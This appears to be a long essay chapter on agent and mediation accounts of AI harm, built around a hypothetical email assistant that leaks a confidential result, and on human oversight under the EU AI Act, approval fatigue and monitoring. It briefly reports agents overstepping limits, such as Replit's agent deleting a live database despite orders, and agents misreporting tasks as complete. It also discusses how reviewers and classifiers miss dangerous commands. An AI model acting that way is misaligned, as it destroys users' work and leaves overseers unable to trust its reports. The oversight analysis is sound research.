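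People may also come to trust a system because they want to hand off a decision. Hüholt's Karlsruhe dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (2026), reports two experiments on this with 5,639 people. Participants chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could decide for themselves or delegate the choice, some to an AI and others to another participant.

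More people delegated to an AI than to a human, 17% against 7% in the first experiment and 28% against 18% in the second. Among people who could delegate to an AI, those who kept the decision rated their responsibility at 4.13 out of 5 on average, and those who delegated it rated theirs at 3.13. Among people who could delegate to a human, the ratings were 3.97 and 3.21. These gaps don't show that delegating caused people to feel less responsible, because participants chose whether to delegate, and those who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to do so.

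Hüholt did randomly assign whether the donation was real or hypothetical. Among people who could delegate to an AI, the average rating of AI's ability to make such decisions was 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a human, the average was 2.47 either way. The difference is small (0.17 standard deviations), but Hüholt takes it as a sign that people think better of an AI when doing so would justify handing it a burden.

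If so, changing the word would not remove the motive. Köbis and colleagues' participants likewise used their program to cheat without anyone calling it an agent. But some of Hüholt's participants may simply have trusted the AI. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, while 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a human, the figures were 4% and 44%.

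### A harmful description can be true

Even if better experiments confirmed all these effects, they wouldn't show that it is false to call a system an agent. If engineers truthfully tell the operators of a power plant that a pump almost never fails, the operators may watch it less closely, but that doesn't make the pump less reliable. Similarly, whether the mailbox assistant changes its replies to win more meetings doesn't depend on how carefully people read its drafts after hearing it called an agent.

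The practical argument therefore gives us a reason to choose our words carefully, but it can't support the mediation account as an explanation. Mühlhoff accepts something like this when he defends his view as a useful stance rather than a truer one. But an accident investigator needs an accurate explanation, and one who avoided agent language to keep attention on the company might overlook a tendency in the model that engineers could have measured and reduced.

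Avoiding the word "agent" might also make some people less careful. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing. Someone who thinks of such a system as an agent that can misjudge or ignore an order may be more likely to make a backup first than someone who thinks of it as a tool and expects it to do as it is told. This is a guess, and the experiments don't support it. Wiles and colleagues asked managers how much authority an AI system should have to make decisions, and the answers did not differ significantly whether the system was labeled an AI employee or a tool.

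Much of Brookings' advice is to name the people involved, and an account that treats AI as an agent can do that too. For example, "The company released a model that it knew tended to reveal confidential mail" attributes a leak to the model's disposition and still makes clear that the company should answer for it.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tests the word "mediator" or a description based on mediation. Petersen and Almor compare an agent with an instrument, and Wiles and colleagues compare an AI employee with an AI tool and a human. The others vary who acts or how much the AI decides. "Tool" is the instrumentalist's word, so a result favouring it would support an instrumentalist's way of talking, and supporters of mediation can't simply claim it as evidence for theirs.

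The difference is easy to see in setting B, where the research leader approves a reply after reading only a summary:

- **Agent.** The assistant told a journalist about an unpublished result.
- **Tool.** The leader used an assistant to answer a journalist and disclosed an unpublished result.
- **Mediator.** The leader approved a reply to a journalist because the summary on her screen left out the unpublished result.

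The third description contains a fact that the others lack, so readers might judge the leader more kindly because of that fact rather than the wording. A fair test would give everyone the same full report of the leak, then vary only the sentence that sums it up.

Carro and Lagnado's fifth study, with 160 people, comes closest to such a test. They described the hacking system as two parts, a language model that planned the steps and an "agentic tool" that carried them out, much as a mediation account would separate the model from the harness. When the user had only asked for money, the user's blame was 28, compared with 50 in the earlier study, where the user did the same thing but they described a single system.

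If this happens generally, a mediation account that lists every component could reduce blame for the people it is meant to keep visible. In setting B, some of that reduction would be fair to the leader, who saw only a summary. But the designer of the approval screen should then get more of the blame, so an experiment on mediation language would also have to ask readers about the designer.

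## Oversight: what each account tells designers to do

Somebody has to decide how to supervise the mailbox assistant, whether people call it an agent or a mediator. Human oversight covers the ways people direct, watch, correct or stop an AI system in use. The agent and mediation accounts imply different kinds of oversight because they attribute harm to different causes.

Under the agent account, designers should give the model thousands of test mailboxes before release, count how often it reveals a secret, and retrain it until the count falls. No set of tests covers every mailbox, so designers should also limit the model's permissions to reduce the damage when it fails.

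On the mediation account, designers should change what the research leader sees, when she has to decide, and which skills she keeps. In setting B, where she approves replies from a one-line summary, she sees too little and has to decide too often. In setting C, where the assistant works alone, she decides only once, in the morning. After a year of this, she may have lost her sense of what each collaborator wants kept private.

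### What Article 14 requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in certain sensitive areas, such as hiring, education and border control (listed in the Act's Annex III), and systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them in or specify them for the organisation that uses the system. The people who oversee it must be able to:

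- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

An extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can make exceptions for police and border authorities.

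None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards companies need. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updates.

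The mailbox assistant would probably not count as high-risk, unless the university also used it to rank job applicants. Article 14 is still a useful checklist for it. Setting B does well on overriding, because the leader can decline any message, but badly on interpretation, because she can't tell from a one-line summary what she is approving.

The item on automation bias only requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The Meta case supports this criticism, since the employee apparently knew that a machine had written the advice and followed it anyway. The 2026 regulation also weakened a related duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to help staff develop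 that knowledge.

### Why a person in the loop misses so much

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation." When a machine takes over most of a job, its operators get less practice and lose track of what is going on. They are then least prepared to step in when the machine fails, which is when their skill matters most.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude that with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument combines several problems that need different remedies. Automation bias leads people to accept a suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue makes them stop paying close attention after approving many requests. Skill loss leaves them unable to recognise a mistake even when they look carefully. A break may cure fatigue, but it won't restore a lost skill, and neither rest nor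 skill helps if the overseer's screen doesn't show the mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues cite many studies of these effects but give few figures for their size. Some of the most relevant figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this led to approval fatigue. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% of the requested actions were safe.

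Anthropic ran a more informative test using dangerous commands. According to the software vendor Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), blocking roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance did not decline.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it has used such results to justify auto mode, in which the classifier replaces most of the user's approvals. The rates also depend on how hard the dangerous commands were to recognise. But if the figures are roughly right, fatigue is the smaller part of the problem, because people missed about five in six dangerous commands even when fresh. They may have lacked the expertise, or a request to approve a single command may have shown them too little of what the agent was doing. An agent account doesn't explain why reviewers miss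 dangerous commands, but a mediation account suggests showing some reviewers the surrounding steps as well, to test whether they catch more.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes and 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. That is plausible, but someone may reject a plan just because they want the program built another way. To test whether people notice danger more easily in a plan, researchers would have to put dangerous steps into plans too.

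The evidence for long-term skill loss is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish colonoscopy study, which was observational, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Both studies examined people who used AI for a task and did not measure how well anyone supervises an agent.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make the models themselves worse. Developers often train models on signs of human approval. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training on that approval would reward such summaries, which would make the next reviewer less careful. They present this loop as a possibility and have not observed it. If it occurs, a model's dispositions would depend partly on the screens its reviewers used, and an engineer who tested only the model would find the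 disposition but not its cause.

### Keeping the overseer able to oversee

Most of the changes that Mitchell and colleagues propose concern the overseer's working conditions. In the mailbox, some of them might look like this:

| Change | In the mailbox | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Commit first | The leader notes what she would tell the journalist before she sees the draft | The draft influences her judgment |
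| Gate risky actions | A reply to the press needs a separate confirmation, with the full text on screen | She clicks out of habit |
| Review in batches | She reads the day's replies to outsiders together before they go out | Constant interruptions |
| Check by machine first | Software marks every sentence that comes from another conversation | Tedious searching |
| Plant errors | Now and then, a test reply contains a made-up secret | Nobody notices that her attention has lapsed |
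| Practise unaided | She answers her own mail one day a month | She loses the skill |

They also want organisations to schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and drop targets that reward fast approval. People should not give approvals that they benefit from.

Airports already plant errors by adding images of fictional weapons to the X-rays of real bags. The method works better for a large staff than for one person. Suppose the leader's rate of catching mistakes is either 17% or 5%, and we plant ten secrets to find out which. She would miss all ten about 16% of the time at the higher rate and about 60% of the time at the lower one, so a score of zero would not clearly distinguish the two. A company with a hundred reviewers could learn much more in a week. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge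 their staff.

Users may not welcome these changes. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people like a system less when it reduces their over-reliance on it. A vendor that adds useful friction may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't, which is a reason to require that friction by law or in a university's purchasing rules.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at aligning models with what people want. They argue that nobody has demonstrated this, and that some failures are unavoidable in a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs. The mailbox example provides a simpler reason for oversight. If the collaborator asked over coffee for the result to stay secret, even a model with perfect dispositions wouldn't have that information, so somebody who does has to supply it or check the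 reply.

### Meaningful human control

A person who can press a stop button may still have little influence over anything else the system does. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard, which philosophers developed partly in response to autonomous weapons. Baum and colleagues adopt the version that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018. It has two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons change.
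- **Tracing.** At least one person who helps to design or operate the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

We could test for tracking with two copies of the mailbox that differ only in whether the collaborator's old message asks for secrecy. If the assistant reveals the result to a journalist in both, it isn't tracking her request. Kenton and colleagues' test for agency is similar, but it changes what the assistant's actions bring about, whereas the tracking test changes what people have reason to want. A system can pass one test and fail the other. An assistant that switches to long replies because they win more meetings behaves like an agent, but if it still seeks meetings after the leader has decided to keep the term free, it isn't under her control.

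The leader in B doesn't meet the tracing condition if she has no idea what the summaries leave out. The designer of the approval screen might meet it, but only if someone can identify and question the designer.

Reasons can also be near to an action or distant from it. Near reasons concern the step at hand, such as sending this draft or braking now, while distant reasons are the plans, values and duties behind many such steps. In an example from Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, a self-driving car responds well to every reason to slow down, merge or give way, but does not respond to the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the assistant in C had a good near reason to answer the journalist's question fully, but failed to track a distant one, the duty of confidentiality.

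Reviewing actions one at a time is a poor way to protect distant reasons, however attentive the reviewer is. Baum and colleagues imagine the assistant declining meetings for a week, each for a good reason, such as a full calendar. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most refusals go to students who need supervision. The leader would never have agreed to that pattern, but she could have approved each refusal without noticing it.

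This leaves the question of whose reasons the system should track. Herman Veluwenkamp argues that it should track reasons that count for or against an action, not whatever motivates the user. If the leader secretly wanted publicity, an assistant that tracked her motives would leak the result. But he acknowledges that if everyone has the same reason to respect a confidence, tracking that reason doesn't make the assistant responsive to her in particular or help establish who is responsible.

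Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons come from her roles. As a supervisor she owes her students time, and as a member of her university she must follow its confidentiality rules. This account works well for people in established professions but gives less guidance for someone who uses an assistant to shop or plan a holiday. They limit it to cases where such a role exists.

### Overseeing before and after

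If the leader can't protect distant reasons by watching each action, she has to state them in advance. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. It adds to the checks people make while a system is running and does not replace them. The work goes round in a cycle:

1. **Agenda.** The leader writes down what the assistant is for, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when no rule settles the matter, and when it must hand a decision back to her.
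2. **Action.** The assistant works within the agenda. Training makes the model responsive to the instructions, and the harness blocks forbidden actions and passes on the cases she has reserved for herself.
3. **Inspection.** She compares a record of what the assistant did with the agenda, looking for patterns as well as single mistakes.
4. **Revision.** She corrects the agenda, and the corrections take effect before the next round.

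Managers have long delegated work to people in much the same way, by setting goals beforehand and assessing the results afterwards. But a new secretary has usually learned a lot about confidentiality in earlier jobs, and the manager can ask whether the secretary understands why it matters. Baum and colleagues think a manager can't rely on either that background knowledge or the answer to such a question with an AI agent, so she has to spell out more.

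The cycle also requires software that preserves the reasons for a rule and its exceptions, rather than a flat list. A busy person has to be able to read the record, and corrections must be possible without retraining the model. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should wait before using a high-risk agent that can't meet these requirements. They cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which some deployed agents reported that a task was complete when it wasn't. The leader should therefore check the harness's log of what the assistant sent, rather than the assistant's own account of what it did.

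Things can go wrong at each stage, and Baum and colleagues distinguish four types of failure. Each suggests where to look for the cause of the leak in C and who should answer for it:

| Failure | How it could cause the leak | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The leader never said which results were secret | The leader |
| Translation | She did say so, but the software turned her rule into a search for the word "confidential" | The provider |
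| Compliance | The rule reached the assistant intact, and it disclosed the result anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | The log showed similar leaks last week, but nobody read it | The leader, or the provider if the log was unreadable |

A leak can also happen when nobody has failed in any of these ways. The leader then owes the collaborator an answer even though the leader is not at fault, which is the strict answerability that Kiener defends.

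The table includes remedies from both accounts. A compliance failure often needs the agent account's remedies, such as retraining the model, although a block in the harness can also help. The other three failures arise in what people write, what the software does with it, and what people read afterwards, so they need the mediation account's remedies.

Baum and colleagues argue that this kind of oversight is compatible with Article 14. The provider would then build a system that people can oversee, and the organisation using it would write the agenda. They leave open whether writing an agenda could count as substantially modifying a high-risk system, which would give the organisation the duties of a provider.

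### An agenda for the mailbox

An agenda only slightly longer than the leader's morning instructions in C would have stopped the leak:

- **Purpose.** Answer routine enquiries. If being helpful conflicts with confidentiality, confidentiality comes first.
- **Boundary.** In replies to anyone outside the group, use only our website and our published papers.
- **Consideration.** Our collaborators have a say in when we announce results, and they may have asked me in person to keep something quiet.
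- **Handover.** If a journalist asks about current work, save a draft and wait for me.

When the journalist asks what the group is working on, the last rule applies, and the assistant leaves a draft for the leader to find after her class. If the assistant doesn't realise that the sender is a journalist, the boundary should still keep the result out of the reply. The boundary is much more dependable if the harness enforces it by cutting off access to other conversations while the assistant answers an outsider. Either way, it no longer matters whether the collaborator asked for secrecy by email or in person.

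The agenda has drawbacks, since journalists have to wait and the assistant can no longer tell a visiting speaker which hotel a colleague has booked. It is also easy to write the right rule after a leak. The same agenda would do little to stop the assistant from telling one student about another's poor marks, because both belong to the group. The leader would have to find that gap by inspection.

The assistant sends 30 messages an hour, or 240 in an eight-hour day, so if the leader reads 24 of them at random, she has only a one-in-ten chance of seeing any particular leak. If the software first picks out messages that use material from another conversation, there may be few enough for her to read them all. The mediation account's advice is practical here because sorting the messages by risk gives her a much better chance of finding the leak in the same amount of time.

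### Guidance ethics

The collaborator whose result leaked has had no part in any of this. Verbeek and Daniël Tijink developed a method, guidance ethics, that could include her. It is a workshop for people who use, build or manage a technology, or live with its effects. Participants begin with a particular technology in a particular place. They then list the people it affects, the effects they expect and the values at stake. Finally, they propose changes to the technology, its surroundings and the way people use it.

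The method follows from Verbeek's idea of freedom, because it helps people shape their relation to a technology as they introduce it. Verbeek and Tijink therefore ask how to guide a technology into use, instead of judging for or against it from outside.

In the university's workshop, the collaborator could say that she often shares results in confidence and doesn't always put the request for confidentiality in writing. This would reveal the specification failure before it caused a leak. The group might then propose a label for confidential threads, a university rule about which emails an assistant may read, and a habit of asking collaborators before the assistant gets access.

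The workshop would be less useful for choosing among these proposals, because participants can't tell from a list of values which change would prevent the most leaks. They also can't learn much about the model's dispositions by discussing them. The method's starting point is also a weakness if the university has already bought the assistant. The collaborator may think no software should read her letters at all, but she would have little room to argue for that in a discussion about how to introduce the assistant well.

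### The illusion of control

Agendas, inspection records and workshops can make a system look controlled when it isn't. Baum and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, citing work by Faas and colleagues on how a human in the loop can legitimise decisions that this person did not really control. For example, a university could satisfy its auditors by filing a new agenda every month, even if nobody read the log.

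Baum and colleagues reply that their framework can't prevent such a pretence but makes it easier to recognise. For example, a real agenda contains reasons and exceptions, while one written for show tends to be a list of boxes to tick. The leader also remains answerable for a leak even when the paperwork is in order. That may motivate her to take inspection seriously, but it doesn't help her find out whether her inspections work.

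The university could test whether the oversight works by sending the assistant a hundred enquiries that invite it to reveal a made-up secret, and counting how often the secret gets out with the oversight in place and without it. If the numbers are about the same, the oversight does little or nothing to prevent leaks. By this standard, the approvals in Anthropic's test were of some use, since they stopped 143 dangerous commands, but anyone who relied on them for safety was mistaken.

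The agent account's remedies can mislead in the same way. A model that leaks nothing from a thousand test mailboxes may still leak from a real one if the tests were too short or too simple, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations. The objection therefore favours neither account, but it is a reason to measure how well both kinds of remedy work. The objection is much harder to answer when a system can hide its actions from the overseer, because the inspection record may also be wrong.

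### Where the advice conflicts

A designer can usually follow both sets of advice by testing the model and improving the screen, but sometimes following one makes it harder to follow the other.

The clearest conflict is over permissions. Someone worried about a model's dispositions will want it to ask before it does anything risky, but people pay less attention as these requests add up. Replacing most of the requests with automatic checks avoids this problem. In Anthropic's test, the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands and people missed 86%. If their misses were independent, adding human review to the classifier would raise the share caught only from 89% to about 90.5%.

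People are still useful as reviewers. A classifier can recognise a command that deletes files, but it has no access to what the collaborator said over coffee. It is better to let software judge what it can, block outright what should never happen, and leave the leader the few decisions that depend on what only she knows. The agenda above follows this plan, since she has to decide only when a journalist enquires about current work.

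Making the model more reliable can also make its overseer less attentive. Suppose the assistant leaks something in 10 of every 1,000 replies and the leader catches half of these, so 5 get out. A better model leaks in only 2, but she sees so few mistakes that she now catches only one in ten. On average, 1.8 leaks get out, which is still a large improvement. If the new model leaks in 6 replies and she again catches only one in ten, 5.4 get out, slightly more than the original 5. A small gain in reliability can therefore do harm if it makes people less attentive, and a company that measures only the model would still report progress.

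Finally, maintaining people's skills can mean withholding a tool that works. If AI helps doctors to find growths, then when they work without it to keep in practice, their patients get a worse examination. Hospitals could avoid some of this by having doctors practise on recorded examinations. The leader can practise on her own mail at little risk to anyone, but she loses the time the assistant was supposed to save.

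For C, a university that can make only one change should probably block the assistant's access to other conversations while it answers outsiders. This protects the collaborator whether the model is badly disposed or the leader is busy teaching, and the university can do it without deciding which account is right.

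## Autonomy: where the mediation account stops explaining

Cutting off access to other conversations limits what the mailbox assistant can leak, but it doesn't explain what the assistant does with the access it keeps. A mediation account would explain this behaviour by starting from something a person did. The more steps a system takes without anyone choosing or reviewing them, the fewer human actions the account has to start from. Verbeek recognised limits to his theory before current AI agents existed, although he found them mainly in medicine.

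### Too close and too far away

The chapter before the conclusion of Verbeek's *Moralizing Technology* (2011) is titled "Morality beyond Mediation". *Handelings(on)bekwame technologie* (Van Driessche, 2012), a Dutch review of the book, explains that for Verbeek, mediation ends where nobody can tell a person's share in an intention from the technology's. The book's example is a man with Parkinson's disease whose doctors implanted electrodes deep in his brain. His symptoms eased, but almost immediately he became manic, uninhibited and megalomaniac. The doctors tried different pulse settings and electrode combinations but found hardly any middle ground. He could either move reasonably well but was manic and had no insight into his illness, or he was mentally normal but bedridden.

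Glasses don't change what their wearer wants, so we can ask what the wearer is looking for and then how the glasses change the view. We can also separate a person's contribution from a hearing aid's. The electrodes, however, changed the person whose wishes we would ask about. In *Cyborg intentionality*, Verbeek (2008) argues that an implant and its wearer form a new entity with its own way of being directed at the world.

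The mailbox assistant has the opposite problem in setting C, where it answers mail alone all day. Nobody would confuse its output with the research leader's wishes, because she is in a lecture room and has no part in the individual replies.

The closest examples to this in Verbeek's work are smart environments. FutureLearn's *Verbeek's theory of technological mediation*, a course text from the University of Twente, says that Ihde's four relations mainly suit technologies that people use. It adds a relation of "immersion" for surroundings that detect people and respond to them, such as a hospital bed that registers when a patient falls out. *Ambient Intelligence and Persuasive Technology* (Verbeek, 2009) discusses a system that gives patients medicine automatically, based on its own measurements, and leaves doctors and nurses less leeway than a protocol would.

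He still counts such systems as mediators because they influence people only within practices that people have fitted them into, and because their design always reflects human intentions. Both points are true of the mailbox assistant. But they would have been just as true if it had sent the journalist a harmless reply, so they can't explain why it leaked the result.

Van Driessche has a more general objection. Verbeek advises designers to anticipate a technology's influence by imagining how people will use it, consulting those it affects and trying out scenarios. Verbeek also thinks a technology deserves trust to the extent that we can link its effects to what its designers and users do and intend. Van Driessche replies that a technology whose effects we can link in this way is an intermediary, which Latour defined in *Reassembling the Social* (2005) as something whose output we can predict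 from its input. On this reading, Verbeek's method works only for devices that have stopped being mediators.

The objection confuses being predictable with changing nothing. An approval screen that always hides the third sentence is predictable, but it still changes what the leader approves. Van Driessche is right, though, that the method needs a reliable link between people's input and the system's output, and that link weakens when a system chooses its own steps.

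Ihde raised a related doubt in *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, a symposium on the book. He thought no one could design good influences into things because designers' intentions go astray too often. Verbeek agreed that relations between people and technologies are unpredictable in principle, but answered that designers can make an educated guess and have a duty to do so. A designer can guess fairly well how people will treat an approval button after a week, but it is much harder to guess what an agent will do in a day of unsupervised work.

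In *Expanding Mediation Theory* (2012), a reply to the philosopher Yoni Van Den Eede, Verbeek adds that people can take responsibility for a technology's influence only if they have a "double vision" of both how it works in use and what it does in its wider context. Autonomous systems, which he wasn't writing about, make this harder because the user may experience nothing while the system is working.

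### Three conditions

These limits suggest that a mediation account can explain an outcome only under three conditions:

1. A human action is under way.
2. The outcome would change if that person's reasons changed.
3. Someone can interpret the system's part in the outcome.

Mediation requires an action by definition, because without one there is nothing to mediate. The requirement about reasons excludes outcomes that a person merely sets off. Someone who slams a car door below a snowy slope may start an avalanche, but the same snow would fall whatever the person wanted from the car. And if nobody can interpret the system's part, calling it a mediator means only that something happened between the action and the outcome. The doctors who adjusted the electrodes were close to that position.

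*Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity* points to a difficulty with any such list. Postphenomenology's general theory is that people and technologies make each other what they are, but its analyses of particular relations seem to assume something purely human that technology mediates only afterwards. Someone who held strictly to the general theory might therefore refuse to start from a person with reasons. But we can explain one leak by starting from the leader as she was that morning, without denying that years of email helped make her that way.

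The conditions apply only to explanation. People may still have to answer for an outcome that fails all three.

### Which condition fails first

| | A: she edits and sends | B: she approves a summary | C: it works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a human action under way? | Yes, she is writing to a journalist | Yes, she is deciding whether to approve | Barely, because only her morning instructions are still in force |
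| Would different reasons change the outcome? | Yes | Yes, because she can open or decline the message | Sometimes |
| Can someone interpret the system's part? | Yes | Yes, by comparing the message with the summary | Yes, if the harness keeps a log |

The leader's reasons still affected the outcome in B, though it may look like a failure because her concern for confidentiality had no effect. If she had distrusted this journalist, she would have opened the message or declined it. A mediation account explains why her wish to be helpful to the press mattered while that concern did not. The summary showed her that the message was a reply to the press but hid the leaked result.

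It is debatable whether she is doing anything in C. We say people are doing the laundry while the machine runs and they read the paper, and Ihde's background relation allows for that kind of use. So C may still meet the condition about a human action, though only weakly. The condition about her reasons can fail outright, and we can test whether it does.

Suppose we repeat the same day 100 times with each of two instructions and each of two models, and count the days on which the result leaks:

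| | "Respect confidentiality" | "Never mention unpublished work" |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30 | 2 |
| Model Y | 30 | 28 |

With model X, the leader would almost certainly have prevented the leak if she had cared more about secrecy and said so. A mediation account can explain the leak by her vague wording and the model's interpretation of it. With model Y, her wording makes hardly any difference. The model's disposition explains the leak, and her action explains only why the assistant was answering journalists.

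Nobody could tell the two cases apart from the leaked reply, because both models leak equally often under the instruction she wrote. An investigator would have to rerun the day with other instructions. In Baum and colleagues' terms, the leak is a failure of specification with model X and a failure of compliance with model Y.

Her reasons can also change too late to affect a reply. If the collaborator phones at noon to ask for secrecy, the leader has a new reason, but it has no effect until she rewrites the instructions. Under anticipatory oversight, she sets an agenda and revises it after inspecting the results, so her new reasons can affect the next round of replies but not those already sent.

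### An algorithm with no human discoverer

Blame is a biased test of these conditions because, after a harm, people have a motive to find a human to hold responsible or to conceal a human's responsibility. The conditions should apply equally to achievements.

3-SAT is the logic problem of deciding whether we can set variables to true or false so that they meet a long list of requirements, each involving three of the variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, a 31-digit number when n is 100. Computer scientists had long assumed that every method for solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with n, which they called the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

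Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it. The expression in the title means the exponent in the running time grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. If the exponent were the square root of n, for example, a problem with 100 times as many variables would have an exponent only 10 times as large. The algorithm also counts how many combinations meet the requirements, which is a harder problem.

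According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with "no human input". It produced 14 million tokens in the process, or roughly ten million words. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The proof also exists in Lean, a system that lets a computer check it.

A result reached with "no human input" still depends on people, because somebody trained the model and gave it computing time. Somebody may also have chosen the problem. If so, that person's reasons help explain why Anthropic has a new algorithm for 3-SAT rather than a theorem about something else, but not why the algorithm works the way it does. Someone who wanted to advance computer science would presumably have received the same ideas as someone who only wanted to test the model.

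The condition about interpretation also fails in part. The paper's page labels the extent of human understanding as "some parts". Lean can verify a proof without anyone knowing why it works, so people can rely on the result before they understand it. The condition can still be met later, though. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

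A mediation account therefore explains the published paper much better than it explains the discovery. The researchers wanted a readable text, and Claude changed how they produced one. To explain the algorithm, we need to know how the model searched, what it tried and what made it give up some ideas and pursue others.

### Encouragement, plans and authorship

Some work falls between these extremes. Anthropic describes how an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. It tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner asked it to try again. Claude then coordinated about 60 copies of itself as subagents for a day and a half. They ran 2,400 commands,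 made thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work, while Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going".

An action was under way throughout, and Sumner's reasons made a difference, because the work might have ended after 650 failures if he had lost interest. But his reasons affected whether the search continued, not which mathematical ideas it found. He deserves credit for persistence, as a patron or a coach might. If the subagents dropped ideas because checks failed, and would have kept them if the checks had succeeded, their behaviour fits the causal definition of an agent as a system that adapts its behaviour to the effects of its actions.

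People play a larger part in most use of AI agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. This suggests that an expert's reasons can guide a long stretch of work without the expert reviewing each step. A mediation account can explain why a program made this way has its features, but it may explain little about an error deep in the code.

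Mathematicians and companies disagree about how to record such contributions. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. Anthropic's practice isn't entirely uniform, since the web page for the 3-SAT paper lists the company as its contributor.

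Each practice serves one part of authorship. Listing Claude records where the ideas came from. A company's signature identifies who will correct the paper if it is wrong. The mathematicians' rule protects the recognition on which people build careers, but it would leave the core of the 3-SAT algorithm without an author if no human contributed to it. This would parallel the responsibility gap, because nobody would meet the usual conditions for credit. It is easier to accept, though, because no victim is owed an apology or compensation.

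For companies, too, the conditions for credit differ from those for blame. A company that says its model made a discovery by itself can't consistently say, when something goes wrong, that a model only does what users tell it. But it can consistently say that the model's search explains the discovery, that the model's disposition explains a leak, and that the company will answer for both. The disagreement about authorship comes partly from using a paper's author line to record both the source of the ideas and who is accountable for them.

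### People built the harness

Someone who wants to extend the mediation account to autonomous systems can reply that people are always involved, because a model acts only through a harness and people build the harness. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes an agent's capability as "mediated capability". The model proposes an action, and the harness determines whether and how it changes anything in the world. Even in C, then, we can start from what the harness makers did when they gave the assistant access to old conversations.

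Shi and DiFranzo also argue that when users stop watching each step, the work of checking doesn't disappear. It moves into the harness. They looked for evidence of this work in 63 public documents about agents, of which 46 were research papers, and counted how many clearly showed each feature:

| Feature | Documents that clearly showed it |
|---|---|
| How the agent gets access to tools | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
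| Where someone can stop it before it acts | 6 |
| Whether an independent party checks the result | 4 |
| How to undo or repair a mistake | 2 |
| How people can challenge an action | 1 |

They chose documents that describe harnesses in detail, so the sample isn't representative, and a system may have safeguards that its public documents omit. Still, an outsider relying on these documents would learn much more about what agents can do than about how anyone could stop or challenge them. In the mailbox case, Shi and DiFranzo's approach would mean tracing the single reply from the permission that allowed it to the procedure the collaborator could use to complain. A complete log would be little use to her if only the harness maker could read it.

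This reply identifies people who can prevent the next leak, but it is weaker as an explanation of what an agent did. The harness explains how the assistant could read the collaborator's message, but not why the assistant leaked it. A different model in the same harness might have read the message and kept quiet. If so, an explanation that mentions only the harness leaves out what made the difference.

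The philosopher Martin Peterson made a similar point in the symposium against Verbeek, who argued that technologies have a kind of intentionality because they help to shape people's experience. Peterson answered that the Matterhorn shapes a climber's experience too. Unlike the mountain, a technology has human makers, but in Peterson's view their intentions don't pass into it, because "an intention is no infectious disease".

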